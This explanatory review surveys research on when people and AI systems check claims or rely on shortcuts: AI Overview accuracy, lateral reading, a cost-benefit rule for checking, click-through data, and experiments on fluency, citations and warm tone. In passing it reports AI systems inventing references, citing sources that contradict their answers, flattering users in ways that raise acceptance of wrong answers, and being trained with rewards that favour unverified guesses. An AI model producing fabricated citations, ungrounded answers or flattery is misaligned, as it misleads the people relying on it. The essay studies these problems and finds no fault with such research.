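# Heuristic shortcuts and effortful verification by people and AI assistants

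## What checking a claim takes, and when a shortcut is reasonable

People who ask a search engine or chatbot a question often get a written answer with links to web pages underneath. They can judge the answer by a heuristic, a quick rule based on an easy cue such as fluent wording or the presence of a citation, or they can verify it by checking its claims against evidence outside the answer. Language models face the same choice when they read web pages to write an answer. Researchers in psychology, education and computer science study how people and models choose, what errors result, and what would make checking worth the effort.

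*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (New York Times, 2026) describes an error in an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google places above its search results. Asked when Bob Marley's home in Kingston, Jamaica, became a museum, the overview answered 1987, which is a year too late, and linked to three pages. These were a Facebook post by Marley's daughter with no opening date, a travel blog that is vague on the point, and a Wikipedia article that gives both 1986 and 1987. Reading them gives someone reason to doubt the answer but does not settle the date. That takes a further source, such as the Jamaican newspaper the Daily Gleaner, which reported the opening one day after it took place on 11 May 1986.

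### Correctness, grounding and verification

The Marley question comes from a test by the AI startup Oumi, which ran 4,326 searches at the newspaper's request, using SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of factual questions. The overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model handled the hardest questions, and 91% in February 2026, after the move to Gemini 3. But grounding, the relation between an answer and the evidence that supports it, got worse. The linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to about 40%. Google objects that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi also graded the answers with its own AI systems, which make mistakes too.

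An answer can also contradict the source it cites, or accurately repeat a source that is false. An overview about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma stated that there was no record of his induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall's website, which lists him as an inductee. Thomas Germain, a podcast host, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship and put himself at the top of the results. A day later Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the championship. Opening a citation therefore directly tests whether an answer is grounded in its source, but tests whether the answer is correct only as far as the cited page is right.

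### Quick judgement and vigilance

Psychologists have long distinguished fast, intuitive judgement from slow, deliberate reasoning, which Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, call Type 1 and Type 2 processing. Unlike Type 1 processing, which is automatic, Type 2 processing requires working memory and lets a person reason about hypothetical situations. They argue that Type 1 processing produces a default response, which Type 2 processing may or may not change. Accepting "1987" would be such a default. To question it, the reader has to consider the date separately from what they believe and ask how it could be wrong.

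Critics of dual-process theories argue that a single kind of rule-based process can explain both intuitive and deliberate judgement, and that the traits usually grouped together (fast with unconscious, slow with conscious) don't reliably occur together. Evans and Stanovich accept the second point and have stopped using the popular labels "System 1" and "System 2". They also reject the idea that fast processing causes all bias and slow processing gives the right answer.

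Putting effort into checking a claim can make people's answers worse. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) gave 22 people four yes-or-no health questions and an interface with Bing search on one side and a GPT-3.5 chatbot, now several generations old, on the other. Confidence rose on all four questions, but accuracy fell on two of them, even though most people used both tools on those two. The share of correct answers fell from 64% to 36% on whether antioxidants help female subfertility, and from 59% to 14% on whether traction helps low back pain. Average confidence on the traction question rose from 2.1 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. Accuracy rose on the other two questions, and nearly everyone ended up right. The correct answer was "no" on both questions where accuracy fell and "yes" on both where it rose, so a general drift towards "yes" could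 account for much of the pattern.

A second line of work starts from the risks of listening to others. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, and that these mechanisms make it safe enough to trust others. They compare this to a crowded street, where people walk without fear because everyone keeps half an eye on everyone else, mostly without noticing. Listeners can be vigilant towards the source, by judging whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and towards the content, by judging whether the claim fits what they already believe. Checking the content takes little extra effort because understanding a sentence already brings the relevant beliefs to mind.

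Other psychologists had argued that people believe first and examine later. In one experiment, people learned made-up facts about Hopi words. If the experimenters distracted them while a statement was being marked false, they tended to remember it as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing followed from "A Monishna is a star" being false, so nobody had reason to put effort into it. When later experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter, people no longer accepted them automatically.

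Readers have less to go on when they apply either kind of vigilance to AI answers. Few know anything that makes 1986 more plausible than 1987 as the year a museum opened, so neither date would make them suspicious, and a generated summary has no speaker whose motives or record they could weigh. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) applies the distinction to language models. The six models in the study, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, nearly always spotted one impossibly narrow margin of error when they reviewed the claim alone. When they saw the claim with three other sources, the impossible figure shifted their estimates about as much as a valid one did.

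### The case for simple rules

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that heuristics are more than a second-best for people who lack time. They define heuristics as efficient processes that ignore information. One of their main examples is take-the-best, a rule for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. A person using the rule ranks the cues by validity, meaning how often each one points to the right answer when it can be used, then goes down the list until a cue separates the two cities and decides by that cue alone. Across 20 data sets, the rule looked up 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights every cue, and it predicted new cases more accurately. Regression fitted the known cases better, but partly by fitting noise.

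Whether a rule works depends on where someone uses it, and Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, treat that as a question for experiment. The rule "accept the overview" was right 91% of the time on the February questions. A link to Facebook is a weaker warning sign than it might seem, because the overviews cited Facebook 7% of the time when they were wrong and 5% when they were right. Seeing such a link would raise a reader's estimate of the chance of error from 9% to roughly 12%.

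For *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites while thinking aloud, and found one strong rule and several weak ones for doing so. In one task, participants compared an article from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, with one from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that split from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article had an abstract, a doctor's name and a list of references. Seven of the ten historians remarked on the references, and several said these made them trust the site more. Sixty per cent of the students judged the College more reliable.

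Every fact-checker chose the Academy. They left the College's page after an average of 32 seconds and opened new browser tabs to look up the organisation in other sources, a habit that Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The fact-checkers averaged 2.0 on a two-point scale for the quality of their conclusions about the College, compared with 0.7 for the historians and 0.16 for the students. Most of the historians and students had read vertically, staying on the site and examining its layout, tone and citations, all of which its owners control.

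Lateral reading isn't always faster. In another task, participants had to find out who paid for a lawsuit over teacher tenure in California. The students found the name fastest, often by taking it from the first page that had it. They took 1 minute 42 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 8 seconds for the fact-checkers, who scanned the search results before clicking and then confirmed the name in a second place. The fact-checkers scored 3.6 out of 4 and the students 2.3, but full marks required confirming the answer, so the scoring partly rewarded the habit under study. The sample was small, and the fact-checkers also had a working knowledge of which outlets to trust, which a novice can't gain just by checking more pages.

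### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can verify everything they read. Whether a given check pays depends on four quantities: the chance *p* that the answer is wrong, the chance *d* that the check reveals the error if there is one, the loss *L* if the error stands, and the cost *c* of checking. The rule is to check when

*p × d × L > c*

Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong (*p* = 0.1), an undetected error would lose the reader £50, and a check that catches 80% of errors takes £1 worth of time. The expected gain from checking is 0.1 × 0.8 × £50 = £4, which is more than £1, so the reader should check. If fluent prose lowers the reader's estimate of *p* to 0.01, the gain appears to be £0.40 and the reader skips the check, although the answer is just as likely to be wrong as before. With these figures, the break-even point is a 2.5% chance of error. A reader can misjudge *p*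 badly and still decide correctly, as long as the estimate is on the same side of 2.5% as the true value.

The choice of check affects *d*. Searching Jamaican newspapers takes more effort than opening the three links under the Marley answer, but only the search could have settled the date. The length of the text also matters. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) describes a text that is equally likely to contain no false claims or two, and a reader who checks some of its claims and finds nothing wrong. To be 80% sure that the text has no false claims, the reader must check 5 claims if it has 10, but 40 if it has 80. To be 90% sure, the reader must check 7 of the 10 or 53 of the 80.

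Checking too much is also a mistake, since a check has value only if its result could change what the reader does next. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner and may pay to test the partner's work. The scenarios state all the odds and costs, so the best choice can be computed. In 32 of the scenarios that offered a test before a possible replacement, the best choice was to skip it. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the test in 29 of these and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would save 0.046. The exception, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose optimally at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

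The rule leaves out the cost of redoing the work once a check has exposed an error, which *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes. If redoing it costs £10, the gain in the example drops from £4 to £3.20. The rule also leaves out the risk that a check will turn a right answer into a wrong one, as must have happened to at least ten of the 22 people on the traction question in the health study. If a check leads the reader to abandon a right answer in more than about one in fifteen cases, at the same £50 loss, it is no longer worth £1. Sperber and colleagues argue more generally that vigilance is worthwhile only if it is reliable enough and takes little enough effort. This risk also lends some support to Gigerenzer and Brighton's objection to the classical advice to search until looking further is no longer worth the effort. That advice assumes that more information is always better,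 apart from the effort of getting it, but they show cases where information lowers accuracy even when getting it takes no effort.

Deciding whether to check an AI's answer also requires an estimate of how reliable the AI is. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a population in which each person solves a task alone, accepts the AI's answer or verifies it. People learn how good the AI really is only by verifying. Using an answer without verifying it gives a noisier signal that tends to make the AI look better than it is. The model assumes this difference, but it is plausible, since someone who stops checking because the answers read well also loses the main evidence that could correct their estimate.

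### Why independence matters

Cross-checking means verifying a claim against two or more sources that don't depend on each other. How much a second source adds depends on that independence. If a yes-or-no claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is right 80% of the time, one source that affirms the claim raises its probability to 80%. The chance that two independent sources would both affirm a true claim is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that both would affirm a false one is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If both affirm the claim, the probability that it is true is therefore 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%.

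If the second source copied the first, it was certain to agree, so the probability that the claim is true stays at 80%. Often a reader can't tell whether it did. If there is an even chance that it copied, the probability rises only to about 86%. Agreement between independent sources raises the probability even more when the claim is a date, because two sources that err separately will seldom give the same wrong year.

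Support for a claim depends on the number of evidence roots, the original records or reports from which pages take the claim. Wineburg and McGrew's participants examined minimumwage.com, which described itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a research organisation with its own respectable-looking website. The same public relations firm, working for the restaurant and hotel industries, had created both. All ten fact-checkers discovered this, as did six historians and 40% of the students. A reader who confirmed the first site's claims on the second would have had two pages but only one root. Presenting several such citations as independent support is called false corroboration.

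### How a search agent works

A search agent is a language model that looks up information to answer a question. It writes a search query, reads the titles and extracts that come back, and opens some of the pages, which adds their text to the model's input alongside the question. It then either searches again or stops and writes an answer. Researchers have also modelled this stopping decision formally. Developers commonly train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many questions, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Where no answer key exists, developers can use a reward model, which is a model they have trained to score outputs. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a date that the agent guessed correctly from one page scores the same as a date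 it confirmed in a newspaper of the time. If the developers also deduct points for each search, the guess scores higher.

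## How often people check AI answers

Surveys suggest that people check AI answers much more often than browsing records do. In a 2026 survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, 42% of people who get news from chatbots said they always or often click through to the original sources. Records of Google searches show that people open the sources of an AI summary in about 1% of visits. People may overstate their habits, but the figures also differ because the survey counts people while the records count visits.

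### What people say they do

The Reuters Institute polls about 2,000 people in each country for its yearly Digital News Report. In its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents in 27 countries say they always or often click through from chatbots to the original news sources, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. These are shares of everyone surveyed, including people who never ask a chatbot about the news. Only 9% do ask, so about 4/9, or 44%, of those users say they always or often click through. Since the Institute rounds both numbers, the true share could be from 37% to 53%.

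The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 42% of people who get news from chatbots say they click through, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The figure is 44% among people who get news from search engines and 36% among those who get it from social media. Chatbot users therefore say they click about as often as search users do, though the Institute warns that the groups differ. People who get news from chatbots follow the news unusually closely.

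Some outlets blurred the difference between all survey respondents and chatbot users. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, wrote that "only 4% of chatbot users" regularly click through, which makes users look about ten times less likely to click than they say they are. The key points at the top of The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) put the 4% in the same sentence as a figure for active users, although the article itself correctly applies it to all respondents. The Global Investigative Journalism Network gives the right number in *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026) but writes that "only 42%" of chatbot users click through, whereas the Reuters Institute wrote that 42% say they do. Press Gazette, a trade magazine, kept that qualification. Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the Digital News Report, explains in the Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that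 low chatbot use is much of the reason the figure is only 4%. She adds that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds better.

People also click for reasons other than checking. Among chatbot users who click through, 51% said they wanted more detail, and The Decoder reports that 44% wanted to verify the news. Click counts also miss people who try to check without clicking. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask the chatbot how reliable a news source is, a check that depends on the chatbot's own judgement.

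The pollster Ipsos asked people in the UK what they would do after reading an AI answer. Reeves (2026) reports the results for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers, in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*. Among ChatGPT users, 26% said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chat-style search. About a third of people felt no need to click if they completely distrusted the source, and about a third felt no need if they completely trusted it. Those who trusted the source treated the publisher's name as a reason to accept the summary, although the name doesn't show whether the summary matches the article.

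Almost 40% of daily AI Mode users finished their search without leaving AI Mode, compared with about a quarter of monthly users. Reeves concludes that habit makes people complacent, but people who are easily satisfied may also be more likely to use AI Mode every day. Publishers have a commercial interest in clicks. The question also covered only media links, so it didn't count readers who would check a government or medical site.

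### What browsing records show

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used data from 900 American adults who let researchers see every web address they visited in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. When a results page had a summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When it had no summary, they clicked a result on 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

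The Ipsos figure for the same Google feature was 34%, while the two kinds of click in the Pew data add up to 9%. The two studies covered different countries and years, and Ipsos counted people while Pew counted visits. Someone who often clicks through on stories they care about can truthfully say so and still ignore the links on nearly every other search. Many of those searches wouldn't be worth checking anyway. If an overview has a 9% chance of being wrong, as in Oumi's February 2026 test, and a check takes 10p worth of time and catches 80% of errors, checking is worthwhile only when an error would cost the reader more than about £1.40.

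The drop in clicks from 15% to 8% also does not measure the effect of the summaries. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. People who type a single word often want to reach a particular website, and would click through to it with or without a summary. Reeves reports a much smaller reduction, 18%, from the Ipsos study.

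Pew Research Center had to reconstruct what people saw by running the same searches again in April, and it collected at most the first three sources of each summary. It counted a click only if the next address a person visited matched a link on the first page of results. It would therefore not have counted a click if a reader doubted a summary and typed a new search or went straight to a site they trusted.

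Visits from Google searches to more than 2,500 websites were a third lower in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat cited by the Reuters Institute. The drop is consistent with fewer people opening sources to check answers, but it could also be because people searched less.

### An experiment that recorded the checking

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded much of what click counts miss. They gave 199 people six four-option multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is now several generations old. Three of its answers, chosen at random, were right, and the other three were wrong. Participants could message the chatbot, press a button for Google results, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened,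 and they earned 10p for each question they answered correctly.

The questions were deliberately hard. One asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The experimenters' answer was bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became better known, and many web pages call it the first. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the most common misleading answer in the search results.

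On any one question, 62–64% of participants opened at least one page. Just over half visited an ordinary website, and 18–25% consulted another AI tool, either a second chatbot or an AI search summary. Over the whole experiment, 28% of participants opened no page, and 13% neither opened a page nor sent the chatbot a message. The chatbot had linked to only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened. Counting clicks on citations would therefore have missed nearly all the checking, though the search button gave participants an easy alternative to the links.

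Most participants either always checked or never did. Of the 199 people, 82 looked something up on ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. When Yazan and colleagues asked afterwards how people had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions and only 33 said they always checked. Some of the 115 may have checked selectively in other ways, such as by using a second AI tool. Even so, people described themselves as more selective than they appeared in the log.

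Participants still made many errors despite all this checking. Yazan and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while the others stay fixed. The coefficients imply rates for a typical question and a participant with average scores who used a neutrally worded chatbot and encountered a wrong answer first. That person would choose the chatbot's answer about 70% of the time when it was right and 44% when it was wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, they would reach the right answer only 23% of the time, because they would often reject its answer for another wrong one. By these estimates, the rate of overreliance (accepting a wrong AI answer) is 44%, and the rate of underreliance (rejecting a right one) is 30%.

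### Trust and the decision to check

Whether an answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked it, but their trust in chatbots made a large difference. Compared with a participant of average trust, one whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about a fifteenth of the odds of opening an ordinary website and a third of the odds of consulting another AI tool. That participant also had 2.7 times the odds of sending the chatbot a message, as people who trusted the chatbot tended to ask it when they wanted to know more.

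The study's design partly explains this. Yazan and colleagues edited each question's right and wrong answers to have a similar structure, and used only answers whose links worked. Participants therefore had few clues on the page about which answers needed checking, so their decision depended on what they already believed. They were slightly more likely to visit ordinary websites when they thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot.

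The paper calls this "prior" trust, but participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task. Someone who checked all six answers and found three wrong would probably have reported less trust. Low trust may therefore have been a result of checking as well as a reason for it. The difficulty ratings have the same weakness, since participants gave them after answering each question.

The chatbot in this experiment was wrong on half the questions. Higher trust raised accuracy when the chatbot was right and lowered it when the chatbot was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject a wrong answer, but also to reject a right one, and overall they did slightly worse. People who felt familiar with the topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. The balance between these errors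 depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. With a tool that is right 91% of the time, the same distrust would lead people to reject far more right answers than wrong ones.

Yazan and colleagues also count people who preferred web search on every question as underreliant. But someone who checks a correct answer and keeps it loses only time.

A general measure of knowledge was more useful. Participants rated how well they understood seven terms, such as "hallucination" and "token". Those who rated their understanding higher did better when the chatbot was wrong and not clearly worse when it was right. They didn't check more often, so they may have judged what they found more carefully.

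### Why a second AI tool seemed to help

People who consulted other AI tools gave more correct answers, but visiting ordinary websites made no difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants had the chatbot's answer in mind when they searched, and stopped at the first page that agreed with it. The questions would have made this worse, because the chatbot's wrong answers came from misleading search results. For example, on the question about plant biodiversity in South America, Wikipedia's list ranked Venezuela above Colombia, so anyone who checked it would have found support for the chatbot's wrong answer.

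They also recommend using other AI tools to check answers, but their results only weakly support this. When they separated differences between people from differences within each person's own answers, they found the effect only between people. Those who generally used more AI tools were more accurate, but people did no better on the questions where they used more tools than usual. The people who turn to a second AI tool may just be better at this kind of task. The benefit was also clear only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, consulting another tool had no statistically significant effect. Because the extension recorded web addresses but not page contents, nobody knows whether the second tool gave the right answer, or whether it drew on the same misleading pages as the first.

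### The effect of a warm tone

Half the experiment tested the effect of the chatbot's manner. Each participant used either a neutral chatbot or a warm one, assigned at random. The warm one gave the same answers but added emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. The warm style didn't change how often people checked the answers, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong one. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining their decisions, and four of them viewed it negatively.

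A simpler reading than Yazan and colleagues' is that warmth makes people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. They treat the effect as specific to wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was nearly as large and only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057, against 0.030 for wrong answers). Warmth also did not significantly lower accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because some of the people who resisted the neutral chatbot's error chose a different wrong option.

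The checking rates in this experiment are probably higher than in everyday life. Participants had a tutorial, a search button and a payment for accuracy, and they knew the extension was recording them. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension. The log could have missed some checking, because participants could delete addresses from it or use another browser.

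### How academic researchers check

A log of web addresses shows that someone checked an answer, but it seldom shows why. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) asked 16 academic researchers to think aloud for half an hour while they used a chatbot for their own work. The participants didn't know the study was about verification. Most used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and others used Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity. All of these versions are now old.

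Researchers often checked an answer because it conflicted with something they already knew. Two participants went to the source when they suspected that the chatbot had credited a claim to the wrong author. Others noticed that a summary didn't sound like the paper's authors, or that it had merged two items from the paper's list. Bold statements without a reference and past experience of invented references also made people suspicious. Three participants saw that a long answer cited no more than five references in its text but listed many more at the end (33 in one case), and two of them looked into it.

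These triggers work best for people who already know the subject and need them least. Participants who knew a paper well checked its summary selectively, while those reading about something new often accepted what they got. One researcher admitted accepting plausible-sounding answers on an unfamiliar topic. Six participants noticed inaccuracies but let them stand, including one who saw that the chatbot had named the wrong version of a model and decided that it "kind of doesn't matter". After finding that one quotation was genuine, a participant accepted the next two without checking them.

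The most common strategy was to open the source and look for the claim. It worked well when the chatbot had kept the source's wording or given a page number. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory", found nothing, dropped the word "theory" and found the passage. Others gave up because the chatbot had paraphrased too freely for a text search to work.

Asking the chatbot for its sources was less reliable. One researcher working in a new field asked three times and received invented references in perfect academic format, along with the same two partly relevant links. She then couldn't find the reference on the linked page or in Google Scholar. Visani Scozzi and colleagues class this as a failed strategy because she never got a usable source, but it did work as a test of the chatbot's answer. Another participant discarded a suitable paper because he trusted a research tool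 that wrongly labelled it a "systematic review".

Some participants compared answers from different chatbots. One was reassured when ChatGPT and Gemini gave the same answer, although two models can repeat the same mistake if they draw on the same web pages. Another participant didn't trust ChatGPT's arithmetic in a worked example and redid the calculation in a programming tool, which tested the result without relying on a second chatbot.

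The study doesn't show how often any of this happens. Sixteen people are too few to estimate rates, and participants didn't voice most of their quick decisions not to check, so the researchers couldn't observe them. Six participants also said they put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other work. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that this moment may never come, and that people go on reasoning from what they first took to be true. The half-hour sessions were too short to show who checked later.

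## What people accept in place of checking

When people accept an answer without checking it, something about it has usually satisfied them. It may read well, come with citations, or give them an answer where they had none. Experimenters have studied each of these cues, mostly by changing one feature of a chatbot's replies and measuring how much people believe or copy them.

### Fluent wording

Researchers at Radboud University varied whether a chatbot's replies were fluent or curt and whether their content was true or invented. Users rated a fluent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information, according to the university's research news page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

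Users may still have valued true content despite the tie, because those two chatbots differed in both fluency and accuracy. Suppose users rate a curt chatbot with invented content 3 out of 7, and fluent language and true content each add a point. A fluent, wrong chatbot and a curt, right one would then both score 4, while a fluent, right one would score 5. The university attributes the tie to the fluent language. If the two effects simply add up, true content must have raised the ratings by about as much as fluency did. Fluency was still as strong a cue as truth, even though language models write fluently whether or not they are right.

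A chatty manner can have a similar effect. In the experiment that logged people's browsing, warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which people placed more trust in a more conversational chatbot, even when it was wrong.

In ordinary use, how credible people find an AI's reply may depend more on who they are than on how it is written. For *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (2026), Wang had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate, then scored its replies for tone, formality, signs of authority and other features. Participants' own characteristics best predicted how credible they found the replies. Ratings were higher among those who accepted the scientific consensus, followed climate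 news, already knew ChatGPT or were younger. After Wang adjusted for these differences, replies with a more positive tone and richer meaning still got higher ratings. But ChatGPT's replies depend on what people type, so the conversations people chose to have could explain some of that link.

People whose job is to judge answers also rely on wording. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had evaluators grade several anonymised language models in three rounds. The evaluators often mixed up criteria such as correctness, relevance and groundedness, and as the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and let well-written errors pass. The rule for when to check would predict this shift towards easier cues, because dense answers take more effort to check. But each round changed the scoring form as well as the tasks, so the shift may have other causes.

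### Citations

For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students at King's College London use Microsoft's Copilot assistant in the Edge browser. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The students thought aloud while they looked up the benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planned a weekend visit to a city.

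On factual questions, the students trusted the citations regardless of which website they linked to, and mostly saw no need to open them. One said that if the answer had the right information, "I don't want to spend more time on it". Another asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and judged one link reliable because it came from an NHS trust. The site taught people how to talk to someone in distress, with "sage and thyme" as a memory aid, but the student didn't notice this until the interviewer asked what the site was about. The student still thought the answer was correct, because bleeding and bruising seemed a logical drawback, but then began to wonder whether it was true.

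Seymour and colleagues suggest that students bring this trust from academic papers, where citations usually do support the text. Most of the students also thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results, yet they said they would check important answers with a search engine. Copilot does draw on Bing searches. A student who searched again and found the page Copilot had used would confirm that Copilot had copied it correctly, but would still have only one independent source.

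In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how much citations add to people's trust in a chatbot's answers. The answers had no citations, one or five, and some of the citations were relevant while others were random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Those who opened the citations reported less trust. Since people chose whether to open them, checking may have lowered their trust, but people who already doubted the answers may also have been more likely to check.

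Google puts links under both correct and incorrect overviews, so the presence of a citation doesn't help readers tell them apart. Readers could learn more from the linked page, but they would have to open it. Even then, failing to find support is only a modest warning that the overview is wrong, because the linked pages often fail to support correct overviews too.

### An answer where people had none

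Other experiments compare people who can consult an AI with people who can't. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave secretly controlled whether the AI was right.

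People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment for accuracy nor time pressure removed the pattern. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They explain it by adding a "System 3" to the intuition and deliberation of dual-process theory. System 3 is artificial cognition outside the brain, which can support or replace a person's own thinking. Wharton Executive Education (2026), at the business school where both work, presents System 3 as influencing decisions today as much as intuition and deliberation do.

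Explaining this behaviour may not require a third system. In Evans and Stanovich's account, a default answer stands unless deliberate reasoning changes it, and the default could come from an AI as easily as from intuition. Giving some people the same answers from a human adviser would help show whether the behaviour is specific to AI.

While Shaw and Nave measured the accuracy of people's answers, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured whether people would still decline to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People seldom write about such details online, and StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always leave a question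 blank or say they didn't know.

In the first experiment (1a), participants could put each question to the live model. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the next four experiments used wrong answers recorded from it. Experiments 2 to 4 also compared paid and unpaid groups. Paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as an AI summary does above search results. The table gives the average share of the six questions that participants declined or answered correctly.

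| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

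The AI reduced right answers as well as declined questions. In the unpaid half of experiment 3, people without it declined 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. People with it got 87% wrong. Of the 47 percentage points of extra wrong answers, 30 came from a fall in declining and 17 from a fall in right answers, so some people must have given up an answer that they knew or would have guessed correctly.

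Experiment 2 also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Without the AI, unpaid participants averaged 30, close to the 28% of questions they got right. With it, they averaged 76 and got 10% right. Paid participants with the AI averaged 74 and got 17% right, a slightly smaller gap. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking about confidence encouraged people to guess, since far fewer declined to answer in this experiment than in the others. They dropped the question from experiment 3 and reminded the paid participants of the payments before every film question.

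People may have declined to answer less often with the AI partly because of low effort, more than because their sense of what they knew had changed. Marcoccia and colleagues counted blank answers and random typing as declining, so someone rushing through an unpaid survey without the AI might type nonsense and be counted as withholding judgement. The same person could copy an answer from the AI almost as quickly. Low effort would explain less of the fall in the paid groups, where copying a wrong answer cost money.

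### Whether deferring was a mistake

It makes sense to follow an adviser who is usually right, even though some of the advice will be wrong. An experimenter who shows people only the bad advice will record only errors, although the same habit might serve those people well elsewhere. To avoid this problem, Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong. They argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain why people declined less often, because the advice was usually wrong.

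But whether it was sensible depends on what participants had reason to believe, and they knew much less about the AI than the experimenters did. They never saw the model's name, so they had to judge it mostly by their experience of other chatbots. Expectations based on that experience would have been fairly accurate for newer models. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but were often right on the other five. Someone who expected a chatbot to be right three times out of four would have reported a confidence of about 75, almost exactly the average in experiment 2.

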